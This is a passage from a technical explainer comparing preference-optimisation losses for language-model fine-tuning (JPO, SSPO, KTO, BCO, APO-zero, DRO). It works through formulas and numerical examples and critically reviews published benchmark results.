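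$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{JPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_w,y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_w,y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_l,y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_l,y_l)}\right)\right].$$

Since $\pi(x,y)=\pi(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)$, this adds a term for how much more or less likely the model has become to write each prompt. Bansal and colleagues call this term a correction factor. In theory the correction is exact, because if the model treats prompt and response as one text, the optimal policy has a single normalising constant for all texts, which cancels in every comparison.

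In the two-prompt example, suppose the reference model gives the two prompts equal probability. The optimal joint policy then gives A a probability of 0.88 and B 0.12. This adds 0.57 to the implicit rewards of A's responses and subtracts 1.43 from those of B's, which supplies the missing difference of 2. The implicit reward of A's worse response is now correctly 1 higher than that of B's better response.

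The drawback is that the model can satisfy a comparison just by becoming more likely to generate prompt A, without answering either prompt better. DPO code normally leaves out the prompt's probability, so anyone adapting the code has to add it back.

Bansal and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and had ChatGPT compare its answers to 500 test prompts with the datasets' reference responses. The win rates were:

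| Method | Reddit summaries | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 43.8 | 57.4 |
| DPO | 67.7 | 71.7 |
| KTO | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| JPO | 72.9 | 75.0 |

JPO had an advantage because it trained on the cross-prompt comparisons as well as the ordinary ones, about twice as many in total as DPO. On the summaries, a half-and-half mix the same size as DPO's training set scored 71.9, so most of the gain over DPO remains. Cross-prompt comparisons alone gave 71.7, which is striking given that no two compared responses share a prompt, although KTO scored 71.4 without any new judgements. ChatGPT supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, which may have inflated the scores of all the trained models. SimPO wasn't tested.

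Summarising Reddit posts is also a favourable case, since the task is the same for every prompt. Bansal and colleagues expect trouble when requests are mixed, such as when comparing an answer about cooking fried rice with one about stealing a neighbour's wifi, and suggest comparing only responses to similar prompts. Choosing the comparisons well would matter anyway, because 10,000 responses allow about 50 million pairs.

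### Generating the missing response

If a prompt has only one response, a model can generate a second, and the pair can then be used for DPO or SimPO. The remaining problem is to decide which response is better.

The easiest way to order the pair is to assume that a thumbs-up response beats the new one and a thumbs-down response loses to it. For the tide question, the confident guess would lose to whatever the model writes next, perhaps a reply asking which port the user means. How well this works depends on how often users approve. Suppose the logged and new responses come from the same model, and users approve of a share $a$ of its responses to a given prompt. Then the pair contains one good and one bad response with probability $2a(1-a)$, and the assumed order is right in those cases. Otherwise both responses are good or both are bad, and the order is no better than chance. At $a=0.5$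 half the pairs are informative, but at 0.9 or 0.1 only 18% are. If the model has improved since the log was made, some thumbs-up responses will also be worse than the new ones, and training on those pairs would undo part of the improvement.

A judge can label the pairs instead, which requires one judgement per record. But a judge who sees both responses has little need for the user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so most of the training signal comes from the judge rather than the users.

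Spread Preference Annotation (SPA; Kim and colleagues, 2025) needs no outside judge. It starts from a small set of human comparisons, generates two responses to each new prompt, and ranks them by the current model's DPO implicit reward. This adds prompts and responses but no new human opinion, so the model can reinforce its own ranking mistakes. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested SPA with 611 and 6,113 pairs from UltraFeedback. It reported win rates on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for the judge's bias towards long answers. SPA did slightly better than DPO trained on the same pairs. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, it scored 18.2% against 17.0% with 611 pairs, and 19.1% against 18.0% with 6,113. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gains were 1.3 and 1.5 points.

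### Training a reward model on the single labels

Developers can make more use of the users' labels by first training a reward model on them. They fit a classifier to predict thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the prompt and response, sample several new responses to each prompt, score them, and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest. The classifier's scores include the prompt's own log-odds of approval, which distort comparisons between prompts but cancel within each pair because both responses share a prompt. A perfect classifier would therefore order every pair correctly.

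A real classifier can predict labels accurately without learning which of two responses to the same prompt is better. If users approve of 90% of responses to half the prompts in a log and 10% of responses to the other half, a classifier that reads only the prompt can predict the label correctly 90% of the time. But it gives every response to a prompt the same score, so any pairs built from its scores are noise. With one response per prompt, the classifier can learn what makes a response good only by comparing responses to different prompts. Its accuracy on held-out labels is weak evidence that it has learned this, and a few hundred comparisons between responses to the same prompt would be a much better check. Picking the highest- and lowest-scoring of many samples also selects the responses that the classifier misjudges most.

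In the nearest experiment, labelling new pairs brought no dependable gain, even though the reward model was trained on pairs. The method, Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling (SSRM; He and colleagues, 2024), labels new pairs with a reward model, keeps those labelled with high confidence, and repeats. Lee and colleagues ran three rounds with generated responses and a confidence cutoff of 0.8. They tested Mistral and Llama, each with 611 and 6,113 human pairs. SSRM beat SimPO trained on the human pairs alone by 0.6 to 2.1 points in three of the four combinations, and did worse by 1.9 points in the fourth.

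### Guessing labels from a small paired set

Lee and colleagues' method, Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization (SSPO), trains on a few pairs and a large collection of unjudged single responses. In each step, it computes SimPO's reward for the preferred and rejected responses in the current batch of pairs, estimates the distribution of rewards for each group, and finds the threshold that separates the groups with the fewest errors. It then guesses a label for each unjudged response, good if its reward is above the threshold and bad if below. The loss adds SimPO on the pairs to a logistic loss on the guessed labels. The pairs have all the weight at the start of training, and their weight then falls towards their share of the data (about 3% with 611 pairs).

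The second part is the single-response version of SimPO from the previous section, but with a threshold that moves during training and labels predicted by the model instead of users' labels. It has the same weakness on prompts of different kinds, and training also reinforces the wrong labels. Lee and colleagues' formula pushes responses hardest at the threshold, where the predicted labels are least reliable, and only weakly far above it, although they describe the push there as strong.

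They also prove that, if the two groups are far enough apart, a threshold separating all the preferred responses from all the rejected ones exists with high probability. This condition is demanding, because with 611 pairs, normally distributed rewards and 95% confidence, their bound requires the group averages to be about nine standard deviations apart.

The unjudged responses were 20,786 examples from UltraChat, a collection of model-written conversations intended for SFT. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

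| Method | Mistral, 611 pairs | Mistral, 6,113 pairs | Llama 3, 611 pairs | Llama 3, 6,113 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.0 | 18.0 | 12.1 | 13.0 |
| SimPO | 13.2 | 18.1 | 14.3 | 13.0 |
| KTO | 16.4 | 18.8 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| SSPO | 26.7 | 30.0 | 14.8 | 20.7 |
| SimPO plus SFT on UltraChat | 25.1 | 27.3 | – | – |
| DPO plus SFT on UltraChat | 26.5 | 29.5 | – | – |

With 611 pairs, SSPO doubles SimPO's score on Mistral and beats KTO by about ten points. The gain comes mostly from the extra text, and the guessed labels add little. DPO combined with plain imitation of the UltraChat responses, treating every one as good, comes within 0.2 and 0.5 points of SSPO (last row). Lee and colleagues' case study fits this explanation. When asked how to sew on a button, the SSPO model gave step-by-step instructions much like those in an UltraChat guide to the same task, which imitation alone could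 produce.

Lee and colleagues' toy experiment also produced an odd result. GPT-2 was trained to prefer the shortest word in a prompt to the longest, using a few pairs and 1,000 unlabelled examples. When they swapped half the labels, the pairs no longer indicated which word was preferred. SSPO still reached 76% accuracy with 10 pairs, but only 56% with 100. The 76% can't have come from the preferences in the labels. It may have come from chance or from the model's initial bias towards short, common words.

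SSPO solves a slightly different problem from that of a developer with a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It needs some real pairs to set the threshold, and it does not use users' ratings of single responses.

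## Losses for binary labels: KTO and BCO

KTO and BCO (Binary Classifier Optimization) train directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, without adding responses, judgements or pairs. Both take DPO's implicit reward $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$, subtract a reference point $c$, and treat $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y) - c)$ as the predicted probability that a user will like the response. Ignoring the weights for good and bad examples, KTO's loss on a record is one minus the probability predicted for the label the user gave, and BCO's loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. They also choose $c$ differently, which seems to matter more than the logarithm.

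### The KTO loss

Ethayarajh and colleagues based the KTO loss function on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. In this theory, people judge an outcome $z$ as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point $z_0$. They value a gain at $(z-z_0)^\alpha$ and a loss at $-\lambda(z_0-z)^\alpha$. Kahneman and Tversky's experiments gave median values of 0.88 for $\alpha$ and 2.25 for $\lambda$, so each extra unit matters a little less than the one before, and a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size.

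The exponent makes training numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced this curve with the logistic function, which also flattens out in both directions. The KTO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y) - \beta z_0\big) & \text{if the response is good,} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta z_0 - \hat r_\theta(x,y)\big) & \text{if it is bad.} \end{cases}$$

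The value $v$ of a response increases as its implicit reward rises above the reference point $\beta z_0$ if the response is good, or falls below that point if it is bad. The developer sets the weights $\lambda_D$ for good examples and $\lambda_U$ for bad ones, and $\lambda_y$ is the weight for the example in question. Subtracting $v$ from $\lambda_y$ serves only to keep the loss above zero.

Little of the psychology remains in this formula. The logistic curve is symmetric for gains and losses, so any loss aversion has to come from the weights, and at their default value of 1 there is none. For most tasks, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good examples slightly more total weight than the bad ones, which is the opposite of loss aversion. They also concede that people almost certainly don't judge text by the same value function they use for money. The loss function can be judged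 as a way of training a classifier, independently of the psychology.

### The reference point

In theory, $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so $\beta z_0$ is the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses. A good response counts as a gain only if its implicit reward exceeds that average.

According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, the reference point $z_0$ forces the model to learn what in particular made a liked response good, because making the response more probable in some blunt way also raises the KL divergence and doesn't improve the loss. But the training code treats $z_0$ as a constant when it computes gradients, so $z_0$ only changes how much weight each example gets, and nothing in the gradient directly penalises a rising KL.

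Computing $z_0$ exactly would require sampling from the policy throughout training, which is slow. KTO instead reuses the responses already in the batch and attaches each one to the wrong prompt. In a batch of $m$ examples, it pairs prompt 1 with response 2, prompt 2 with response 3, and so on, until the last prompt gets response 1. Writing $y_{i+1}$ for the next response in the batch (with $y_{m+1}=y_1$), the estimate is

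$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\right).$$

The wax instructions, for example, might be paired with the question about high tide. If training has made step-by-step lists more likely everywhere, the instructions become a more likely reply to this question too, and $\hat z_0$ rises. Ethayarajh and colleagues say the correctly matched responses would make a worse sample because people often selected them for being especially good or bad, and their implicit rewards are unusually large.

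Taking the maximum with zero is called clamping. The average over a few mismatched pairs can be negative, although a true KL divergence can't. Clamping reduces the variance of the estimate but biases it upwards. If the mismatched log ratios were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 10, the average of four would have a standard deviation of 5, and the clamped estimate would average 2.0 instead of 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, this moves the reference point by only 0.2. The policy may also learn to avoid bad responses whatever the prompt, which lowers the mismatched log ratios and biases the estimate downwards.

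The estimate needs at least two examples per batch, and Hugging Face recommends at least four per step. Ethayarajh and colleagues say developers can skip the estimate and set $z_0$ to zero if the model has already had SFT on the same responses that KTO will treat as good.

### One good and one bad example

The wax answer A got a thumbs-up, and the tide answer D got a thumbs-down. Suppose that partway through training, the policy's log-probability for A is 12 higher than the reference model's. If A has 60 tokens, each has become about 22% more likely on average. The log-probability for D is also higher, by 7, perhaps because other users liked confident answers. Let $\beta = 0.1$ and both weights be 1. If the mismatched log ratios in a batch of four are 3, −1, 4 and 2, their average is 2, so the reference point is $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$.

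| | A (good) | D (bad) |
|---|---|---|
| Log ratio | 12 | 7 |
| Implicit reward | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Implicit reward minus reference point | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Value $v$ | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Loss | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Weight in the gradient | 0.20, up | 0.24, down |

If the mismatched log ratios had averaged −2, the clamp would have set $\hat z_0$ to 0, giving A a value of 0.77 and D a value of 0.33.

All four examples in the batch share one reference point, so KTO can't adjust for how hard each prompt is. Using the exact KL divergence for each prompt as the reference point wouldn't solve this. In the earlier example of two prompts with the same optimal policy, the exact KL divergence at the optimum is 0.11 for both, but the users' standard corresponds to an implicit reward 2 points higher on the prompt with bad responses. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model on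 a prompt, which is unrelated to whether users like what it writes.

### Why extreme examples stop counting

Let $u = \hat r_\theta(x,y) - \beta z_0$. The gradient of the KTO loss on one example is

$$\mp\,\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

with a minus sign for good responses and a plus sign for bad ones. Gradient descent therefore makes good responses more likely and bad ones less likely. The factor $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$ is the slope of the logistic curve. It peaks at 0.25 when $u=0$, drops to 0.105 at $u=\pm 2$, and is only 0.007 at $u=\pm 5$.

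KTO gives little weight to a good response once its implicit reward is very high, which makes sense because the model has already learned it. DPO also gives little weight to pairs the model has already learned. KTO is unusual in also giving little weight to good responses whose implicit rewards are very low. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $z_0 = 0$, a 200-token response reaches $u=-5$ when its tokens have become about 22% less likely on average than under the reference model. If a user gave that response a thumbs-up, the model is badly wrong according to the training data, but KTO produces only a small gradient to correct it.

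Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this can be an advantage because real feedback is noisy. People click the wrong button, or dislike an answer for reasons nobody else shares. If someone gives a good answer a thumbs-down by mistake, training on the rest of the data will make similar answers more likely, and KTO will eventually stop lowering that answer's probability. But they also point out that some correctly labelled examples are hard to learn. Suppose most users reward confident answers, and a few give a thumbs-up to a response that corrects a false premise in the question. Training on the majority could push that response's implicit reward so low that KTO stops learning from it too, because nothing in the loss distinguishes a hard example from a mislabelled one.

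The mechanism also takes time to work. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so $u=0$ for every example and the mislabelled ones get the full weight of 0.25. Their weight falls only if other examples move the model against their labels. This would never happen with a systematic error, such as users regularly approving a plausible falsehood.

To avoid underfitting, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data. With $\beta = 0.01$, the response at $u=-5$ would move to $u=-0.5$ and have a weight of 0.24. The policy would also be freer to drift from the reference model.

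The same flattening determines what happens when users disagree. If a share $p$ of users like a response, its expected KTO loss (with both weights at 1) is $p-(2p-1)\,\sigma(u)$. When $p$ is above one half, this loss keeps falling as $u$ rises, so KTO pushes the response up without limit, whether 60% or 95% of users liked it. The logarithmic loss has a minimum at $u=\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, which is 0.41 for 60% approval and 2.94 for 95%, so its optimum reflects the size of the majority.

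Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that when judges disagree, a KTO update with equal weights always favours the response that most of them prefer, while the optimal DPO policy can still favour the minority's choice if the reference model strongly did. This outcome is quite unlikely with DPO. When 60% of judges prefer one response and $\beta = 0.1$, DPO multiplies the odds in its favour by about 58, so the reference model would have to favour the other response by more than 58 to 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

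### The 2024 ablations

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO's design by removing or changing one part at a time. They started from Zephyr-β-SFT, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on UltraChat, and trained it for one epoch on UltraFeedback. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics), BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) and TydiQA (questions in several languages), and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

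| Training | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| $z_0$ fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| Concave value function | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| Identity value function | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 |
| No reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 | 36.8 | 9.7 |

The concave version of KTO replaces $\sigma$ with $\log\sigma$, which turns KTO into an ordinary logistic classifier, so badly misjudged examples keep their influence on training. This version loses most of KTO's gains over SFT on GSM8K and AlpacaEval, and it scores below SFT on BBH. These results are the best direct evidence for using the logistic function $\sigma$, which flattens at the extremes.

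The identity version is linear, so every example gets the same weight throughout training and the constant $z_0$ drops out of the gradient. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability of bad responses even when they are already very unlikely, which is a plausible cause of the collapse on BBH. The model's AlpacaEval score is still well above that of the SFT model, so a developer looking only at win rates would have missed the collapse.

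Removing the reference model saves memory, but the version in the table needed a weight of 1.75 on good examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that changing the weight to 1.5 or 2 lowered scores on GSM8K and BBH by several points. This sensitivity is unsurprising, since without a reference model the loss relies on raw log-probability, as a single-response SimPO would.

The case for estimating $z_0$ is weaker. Fixing it at zero lowers the score by 4.0 points on GSM8K, 3.6 on BBH and 0.4 on AlpacaEval. All the GSM8K scores in these experiments are multiples of half a point, as they would be if each model answered 200 problems. If so, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and a 4-point gap could easily be chance. The 11-point gap for the concave version is less likely to be chance.

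Changing settings that Ethayarajh and colleagues regard as adjustable also made large differences. Raising $\lambda_D$ from 1 to 1.33 lowered the BBH score from 52.6 to 45.4, and reducing it to 0.5 lowered the score to 30.5. The altered losses used settings that suited standard KTO, and some might have done better with settings chosen for them. On TydiQA, standard KTO did worse than every altered version except the one with $z_0$ fixed at zero.

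### BCO and its bound on the DPO loss

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, justify learning from binary labels without appealing to psychology. They train a classifier to tell good responses from bad ones, using the implicit reward as its logit (the number that $\sigma$ converts to a probability). They show that the classifier's loss, the binary cross-entropy, is always larger than the DPO loss, so lowering it lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss.

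The proof takes one line. For any numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$-\log\sigma(a)-\log\sigma(b) = \log\big(1+e^{-(a+b)}+e^{-a}+e^{-b}\big) > \log\big(1+e^{-(a+b)}\big) = -\log\sigma(a+b),$$

because $e^{-a}$ and $e^{-b}$ are positive. Now let $a=\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)$ and $b=-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$. The right-hand side becomes the DPO loss for the pair. The left-hand side becomes the sum of two cross-entropy terms, one for labelling $y_w$ good and one for labelling $y_l$ bad. Each term involves only one response.

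The cross-entropy can be a very loose upper bound on the DPO loss. Suppose the implicit rewards are 3 for the preferred response and 1 for the rejected one. The DPO loss depends only on the difference, so it is $-\log\sigma(2)=0.127$. The cross-entropy is $-\log\sigma(3)-\log\sigma(-1)=0.049+1.313=1.36$. Nearly all of this comes from the rejected response, which the classifier labels as good because its reward is above zero.

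Subtracting the same number $\delta$ from both rewards leaves their difference, and so the DPO loss, unchanged. The proof still holds, with the excess terms now $e^{-(\hat r_w-\delta)}+e^{\hat r_l-\delta}$, where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the two implicit rewards. The product of these two terms doesn't depend on $\delta$, so their sum is smallest when they are equal:

$$\hat r_w-\delta = \delta-\hat r_l, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta = \frac{\hat r_w+\hat r_l}{2}.$$

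In the example, $\delta = 2$, so the shifted rewards are 1 and −1. The cross-entropy falls to $-2\log\sigma(1)=0.63$, less than half its previous value but still five times the DPO loss.

Better training shrinks the gap between the cross-entropy and the DPO loss in absolute terms, but not relative to the DPO loss. When the preferred response's reward is 6 higher, the DPO loss is 0.0025 and the lowest possible cross-entropy is 0.097, about 39 times as large. Jung and colleagues warn that minimising an upper bound doesn't always minimise the quantity it bounds. KTO's loss is not an upper bound on the DPO loss, because with weights of 1 its total for one good and one bad response can't exceed 2, while the DPO loss has no upper limit.

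With unpaired data there are no pairs from which to compute a midpoint, so BCO uses one shift for the whole dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y)-\delta)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[\log\sigma(\delta-\hat r_\theta(x,y))\big].$$

Here $\delta$ is halfway between the average implicit reward of the good responses and that of the bad ones, and the code smooths it with a moving average. A shared shift helps only if the midpoint is similar from prompt to prompt. Suppose the implicit rewards are 3 and 1 on one prompt and −1 and −3 on another. The best shifts are 2 and −2, but the shared one is 0, so each pair's cross-entropy goes back to 1.36. The shared shift corrects an error common to all prompts, but like KTO's reference point, it can't correct for differences between them.

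The argument also implicitly assumes that good and bad examples come from the same distribution of prompts. The proof concerns pairs, in which both responses answer the same prompt, whereas BCO averages the good and bad terms separately, and the totals match only under that assumption. Data made by splitting pairs satisfies it automatically, but a real log probably won't. Jung and colleagues give the example of a model that writes well and codes badly, so most of its thumbs-up are on writing requests and most of its thumbs-down are on coding requests. The two averages then cover different prompts, and their sum no longer bounds the DPO loss on either kind. In 2024 Jung and colleagues proposed reweighting the bad examples to match the prompts of the good ones, and Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer* still offers this option.

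### BCO's criticisms of KTO

Jung and colleagues criticise KTO for its vanishing gradients and its clamp. The vanishing gradients can be seen by comparing the two losses on the same good response. BCO weights the response by $1-\sigma(u)$, where $u$ is the response's implicit reward minus the reference point, and KTO multiplies this weight by $\sigma(u)$.

| $u$ for a good response | −5 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
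|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO weight | 0.007 | 0.105 | 0.250 | 0.105 | 0.007 |
| BCO weight | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.007 |

KTO and BCO have similar effects on good responses that the model already favours. They differ on good responses that the model has made much less likely, where BCO pushes hardest and KTO barely changes anything. For bad responses, the two losses have similar effects when the model has made the response much less likely, and they differ when the model favours it.

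The criticism of the clamp is that it stops the reference point from going below zero, even when the boundary between good and bad responses is negative. Suppose training has lowered the implicit reward to about −1 for good responses and −3 for bad ones. BCO sets $\delta$ to −2 and gives both groups a weight of 0.27. KTO, with its reference point at zero, gives the good responses a weight of 0.20 and the bad ones 0.05. As a result, KTO mostly raises the good responses back towards their original probability and does little to separate them from the bad ones.

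In a 2025 revision of the BCO paper, Jung and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with KTO on Capybara, a conversation dataset, and found that the reference point fell to zero early in training and stayed there. They also trained a plain cross-entropy classifier with the shift $\delta$ fixed at zero. It resembled KTO in performance and in how far the model moved from the reference model, while BCO resembled DPO and moved further. Response lengths on Capybara followed the same pattern, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaging 323 tokens after KTO, 324 after the unshifted classifier, 387 after DPO and 417 after BCO.

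These results support the criticism of the clamp but undermine the one about vanishing gradients. Once KTO's reference point has fallen to zero, its gradient differs from the unshifted classifier's only by the extra factor. If the two still behave alike, that factor must have little effect. This is expected when a model stays close to its starting point, because $u$ is then near zero for most examples, which makes the factor close to one half. The shift more likely explains the difference between BCO and KTO.

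Moving further from the reference model isn't an achievement in itself, since the objective behind all these methods includes a penalty for it. It has to bring better responses. Jung and colleagues tested this by training two instruction-tuned models on HelpSteer2 with binary labels, and got these scores:

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B: start | KTO | BCO | Qwen2.5-7B: start | KTO | BCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
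| MT-Bench | 8.28 | 8.24 | 8.32 | 8.43 | 8.30 | 8.59 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected | 20.9 | 23.4 | 28.6 | 31.4 | 28.3 | 30.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 26.9 | 27.8 | 31.4 | 47.7 | 47.8 | 50.6 |

BCO beats KTO in every row, although the Arena-Hard intervals are about two points either way and overlap for Qwen. But KTO hardly changed either model's Arena-Hard score, which suggests that it was undertrained. Jung and colleagues used a learning rate of 5e-7, a tenth of the starting point KTO's developers recommend. For HelpSteer2, they also report raising $\lambda_U$, the weight on bad examples, to 1.58, although 61% of the labels were already bad. Unless that is a misprint, it made the imbalance worse. The table therefore doesn't show that BCO's loss is better than a well-tuned KTO.

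Ethayarajh and colleagues don't discuss BCO, but parts of their paper bear on both criticisms. Their concave ablation is essentially BCO's logistic loss with KTO's reference point, and it did much worse than standard KTO. On the clamp, they had already predicted that $\hat z_0$ would quickly approach zero after SFT on the same good responses, and saw no harm in it. Jung and colleagues also start with SFT, so the collapse they observed may just be this expected behaviour.

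A reference point at zero is also useful because it makes KTO push good responses above their original probability. BCO's $\delta$ instead moves with the rewards, so under BCO, as under DPO, good responses can become less likely throughout training as long as the probability of bad ones falls faster. Whether this is harmful depends on whether the good responses in the data are better than what the model would otherwise have written.

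### APO-zero-unpaired

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, build a family of losses around that question. For data whose preferred responses are better than the model's own, they propose APO-zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)+\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

The APO-zero loss is defined on pairs, but each of its terms uses only one response, so it is easy to split into separate losses for single responses. Hugging Face's KTO trainer offers this version as "apo_zero_unpaired". It is KTO with the KL term fixed at zero, so training doesn't need the extra pass through the model to estimate that term and can use a batch size of one.

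D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared APO-zero with a paired version of KTO that keeps the KL term. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 18 passes through four sets of pairs, all built on the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and saved the model after each pass. The table shows the change in accuracy on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers.

| Source of the preferred responses | Best of 18: KTO | Best of 18: APO-zero | Average: KTO | Average: APO-zero |
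|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models, mostly weaker | −1.00 | 0.80 | −2.89 | −1.99 |
| The model itself, picked by GPT-4-turbo | 2.45 | 4.65 | −0.51 | 0.02 |
| The model itself, revised by GPT-4-turbo | 2.15 | 7.65 | 0.79 | 2.93 |
| GPT-4-turbo | −1.20 | −1.70 | −5.21 | −2.72 |

APO-zero beats KTO on the first three sets. On the last, the order depends on whether the best checkpoint or the average is used. In a later version of the benchmark, KTO clearly leads on that set, with a best result of 2.25 against −4.85 for APO-zero. The last set fits the theory behind APO-zero poorly, because GPT-4-turbo's responses are better than the model's. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues think the two responses in each pair differed in too many irrelevant ways. Plain SFT on the preferred responses beat every contrastive loss on this set.

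These experiments used intact pairs, so they don't show how the single-response version performs. The Zephyr ablation comes closer to testing that. In it, KTO with $z_0$ fixed at zero, which is the same loss as APO-zero-unpaired, scored slightly below standard KTO on all four benchmarks in the table. Dropping the KL term mostly helped on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and slightly hurt on Zephyr, by margins that may partly be noise. Neither experiment settles whether the KL estimate is worth computing.

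Hugging Face advises using APO-zero-unpaired when the good responses are better than the model's usual output. Answers with a thumbs-up probably meet this condition if they come from a recent log of the model's own answers, but they may not if they come from an old log of a weaker model. In that case, raising their probability could make the current model worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues see the same danger in KTO. Their remedy for pairs, APO-down, lowers the probability of both responses, and the rejected one's by more. But its loss contains the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards, so it can't use a log of single responses.

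## Losses for ratings: DRO, InfoNCA and NCA

KTO and BCO can use ratings only once they are converted to thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) uses ratings directly and estimates a separate baseline for each prompt. InfoNCA and NCA also use ratings directly, but they need several rated responses to every prompt.

### The DRO loss

Under the optimal policy, the implicit reward of every response equals $r(x,y)-V(x)$, where $V(x)=\beta\log Z(x)$ is the value of the prompt. Richemond and colleagues, who write $\tau$ for $\beta$, turn this condition into a regression. They replace the optimal policy with the model in training, let a second function $V_\varphi(x)$ estimate the value, and penalise the squared difference between the two sides:

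$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - V_\varphi(x) - \hat r_\theta(x,y)\big)^2\Big].$$

Suppose a response has a reward of 0.8 and the current estimate of $V(x)$ is 0.5. The target for its implicit reward is then 0.3. Training makes the response more likely if its implicit reward is 0.1 and less likely if it is 0.5, even though the rating is the same. KTO has no such target and keeps making a liked response more likely, though the push gets weaker and weaker.

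Richemond and colleagues prove that only the optimal policy and the true value bring this loss to zero, provided the data cover every response the reference model could give. Zero loss means the policy equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ divided by $e^{V/\beta}$. Probabilities must sum to one, so $e^{V/\beta}$ must equal $Z(x)$. A developer can therefore train the policy and the value separately, without enforcing any link between them.

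In the earlier example of two prompts with the same optimal policy, the rewards were 3 and 2 on prompt A and 1 and 0 on prompt B, with $\beta=1$. Suppose the log contains all four responses equally often. Before training, the implicit rewards are zero, so the best estimate of $V$ is the average reward, 2.5 for A and 0.5 for B. The better response to each prompt is 0.5 above this average and the worse one 0.5 below, so the first update is in the right direction on both prompts. $V$ then shifts as the policy changes. The loss reaches zero when $V$ is 2.62 for A and 0.62 for B, which are the two values of $\log Z$, and the implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62 on each prompt.

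If one value had to serve both prompts, the best choice would be 1.78. The better response would then have a probability of 0.64 on A and 0.90 on B, when it should be 0.73 on both.

DRO also handles this example sensibly with binary labels. If a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0, both responses to A have a reward of 1 and both responses to B have a reward of 0. DRO sets the value of A to 1 and the value of B to 0, and leaves the policy unchanged. A loss with a fixed threshold would still push the policy to raise the probability of both responses to A and lower the probability of both responses to B.

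The proof's condition on the data fails completely when every prompt has only one response. The value network could then memorise each rating, and the loss would be zero without any change to the policy. DRO learns from such a log only if the value network generalises, using the wording of a prompt to predict how well responses to similar prompts tend to score. This assumes that similar prompts have similar levels, which is a weaker assumption than KTO's single level for a whole batch, but it can still fail, as with the two requests to prove a number prime.

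### Why the value has to be right

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a value estimate $V(x)$ often serves only to reduce noise. The model samples its own responses, and the trainer multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by $r-V$. The log-probability gradients average to zero over the model's own responses, so any $V(x)$ gives the same update on average.

DRO learns from logged responses, whose distribution differs from the policy's. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses and the policy gives each a probability of 0.5, but 90% of the records for that prompt contain the first one. Let the policy's only parameter be the log-odds of the first response. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for the first response and −0.5 for the second, which averages to 0 over the policy's own responses but 0.4 over the log. If the estimate of $V$ is one point too low, every logged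 response looks one point better than it is, and the update pushes the policy an extra 0.4 towards the first response only because that response is common in the log.

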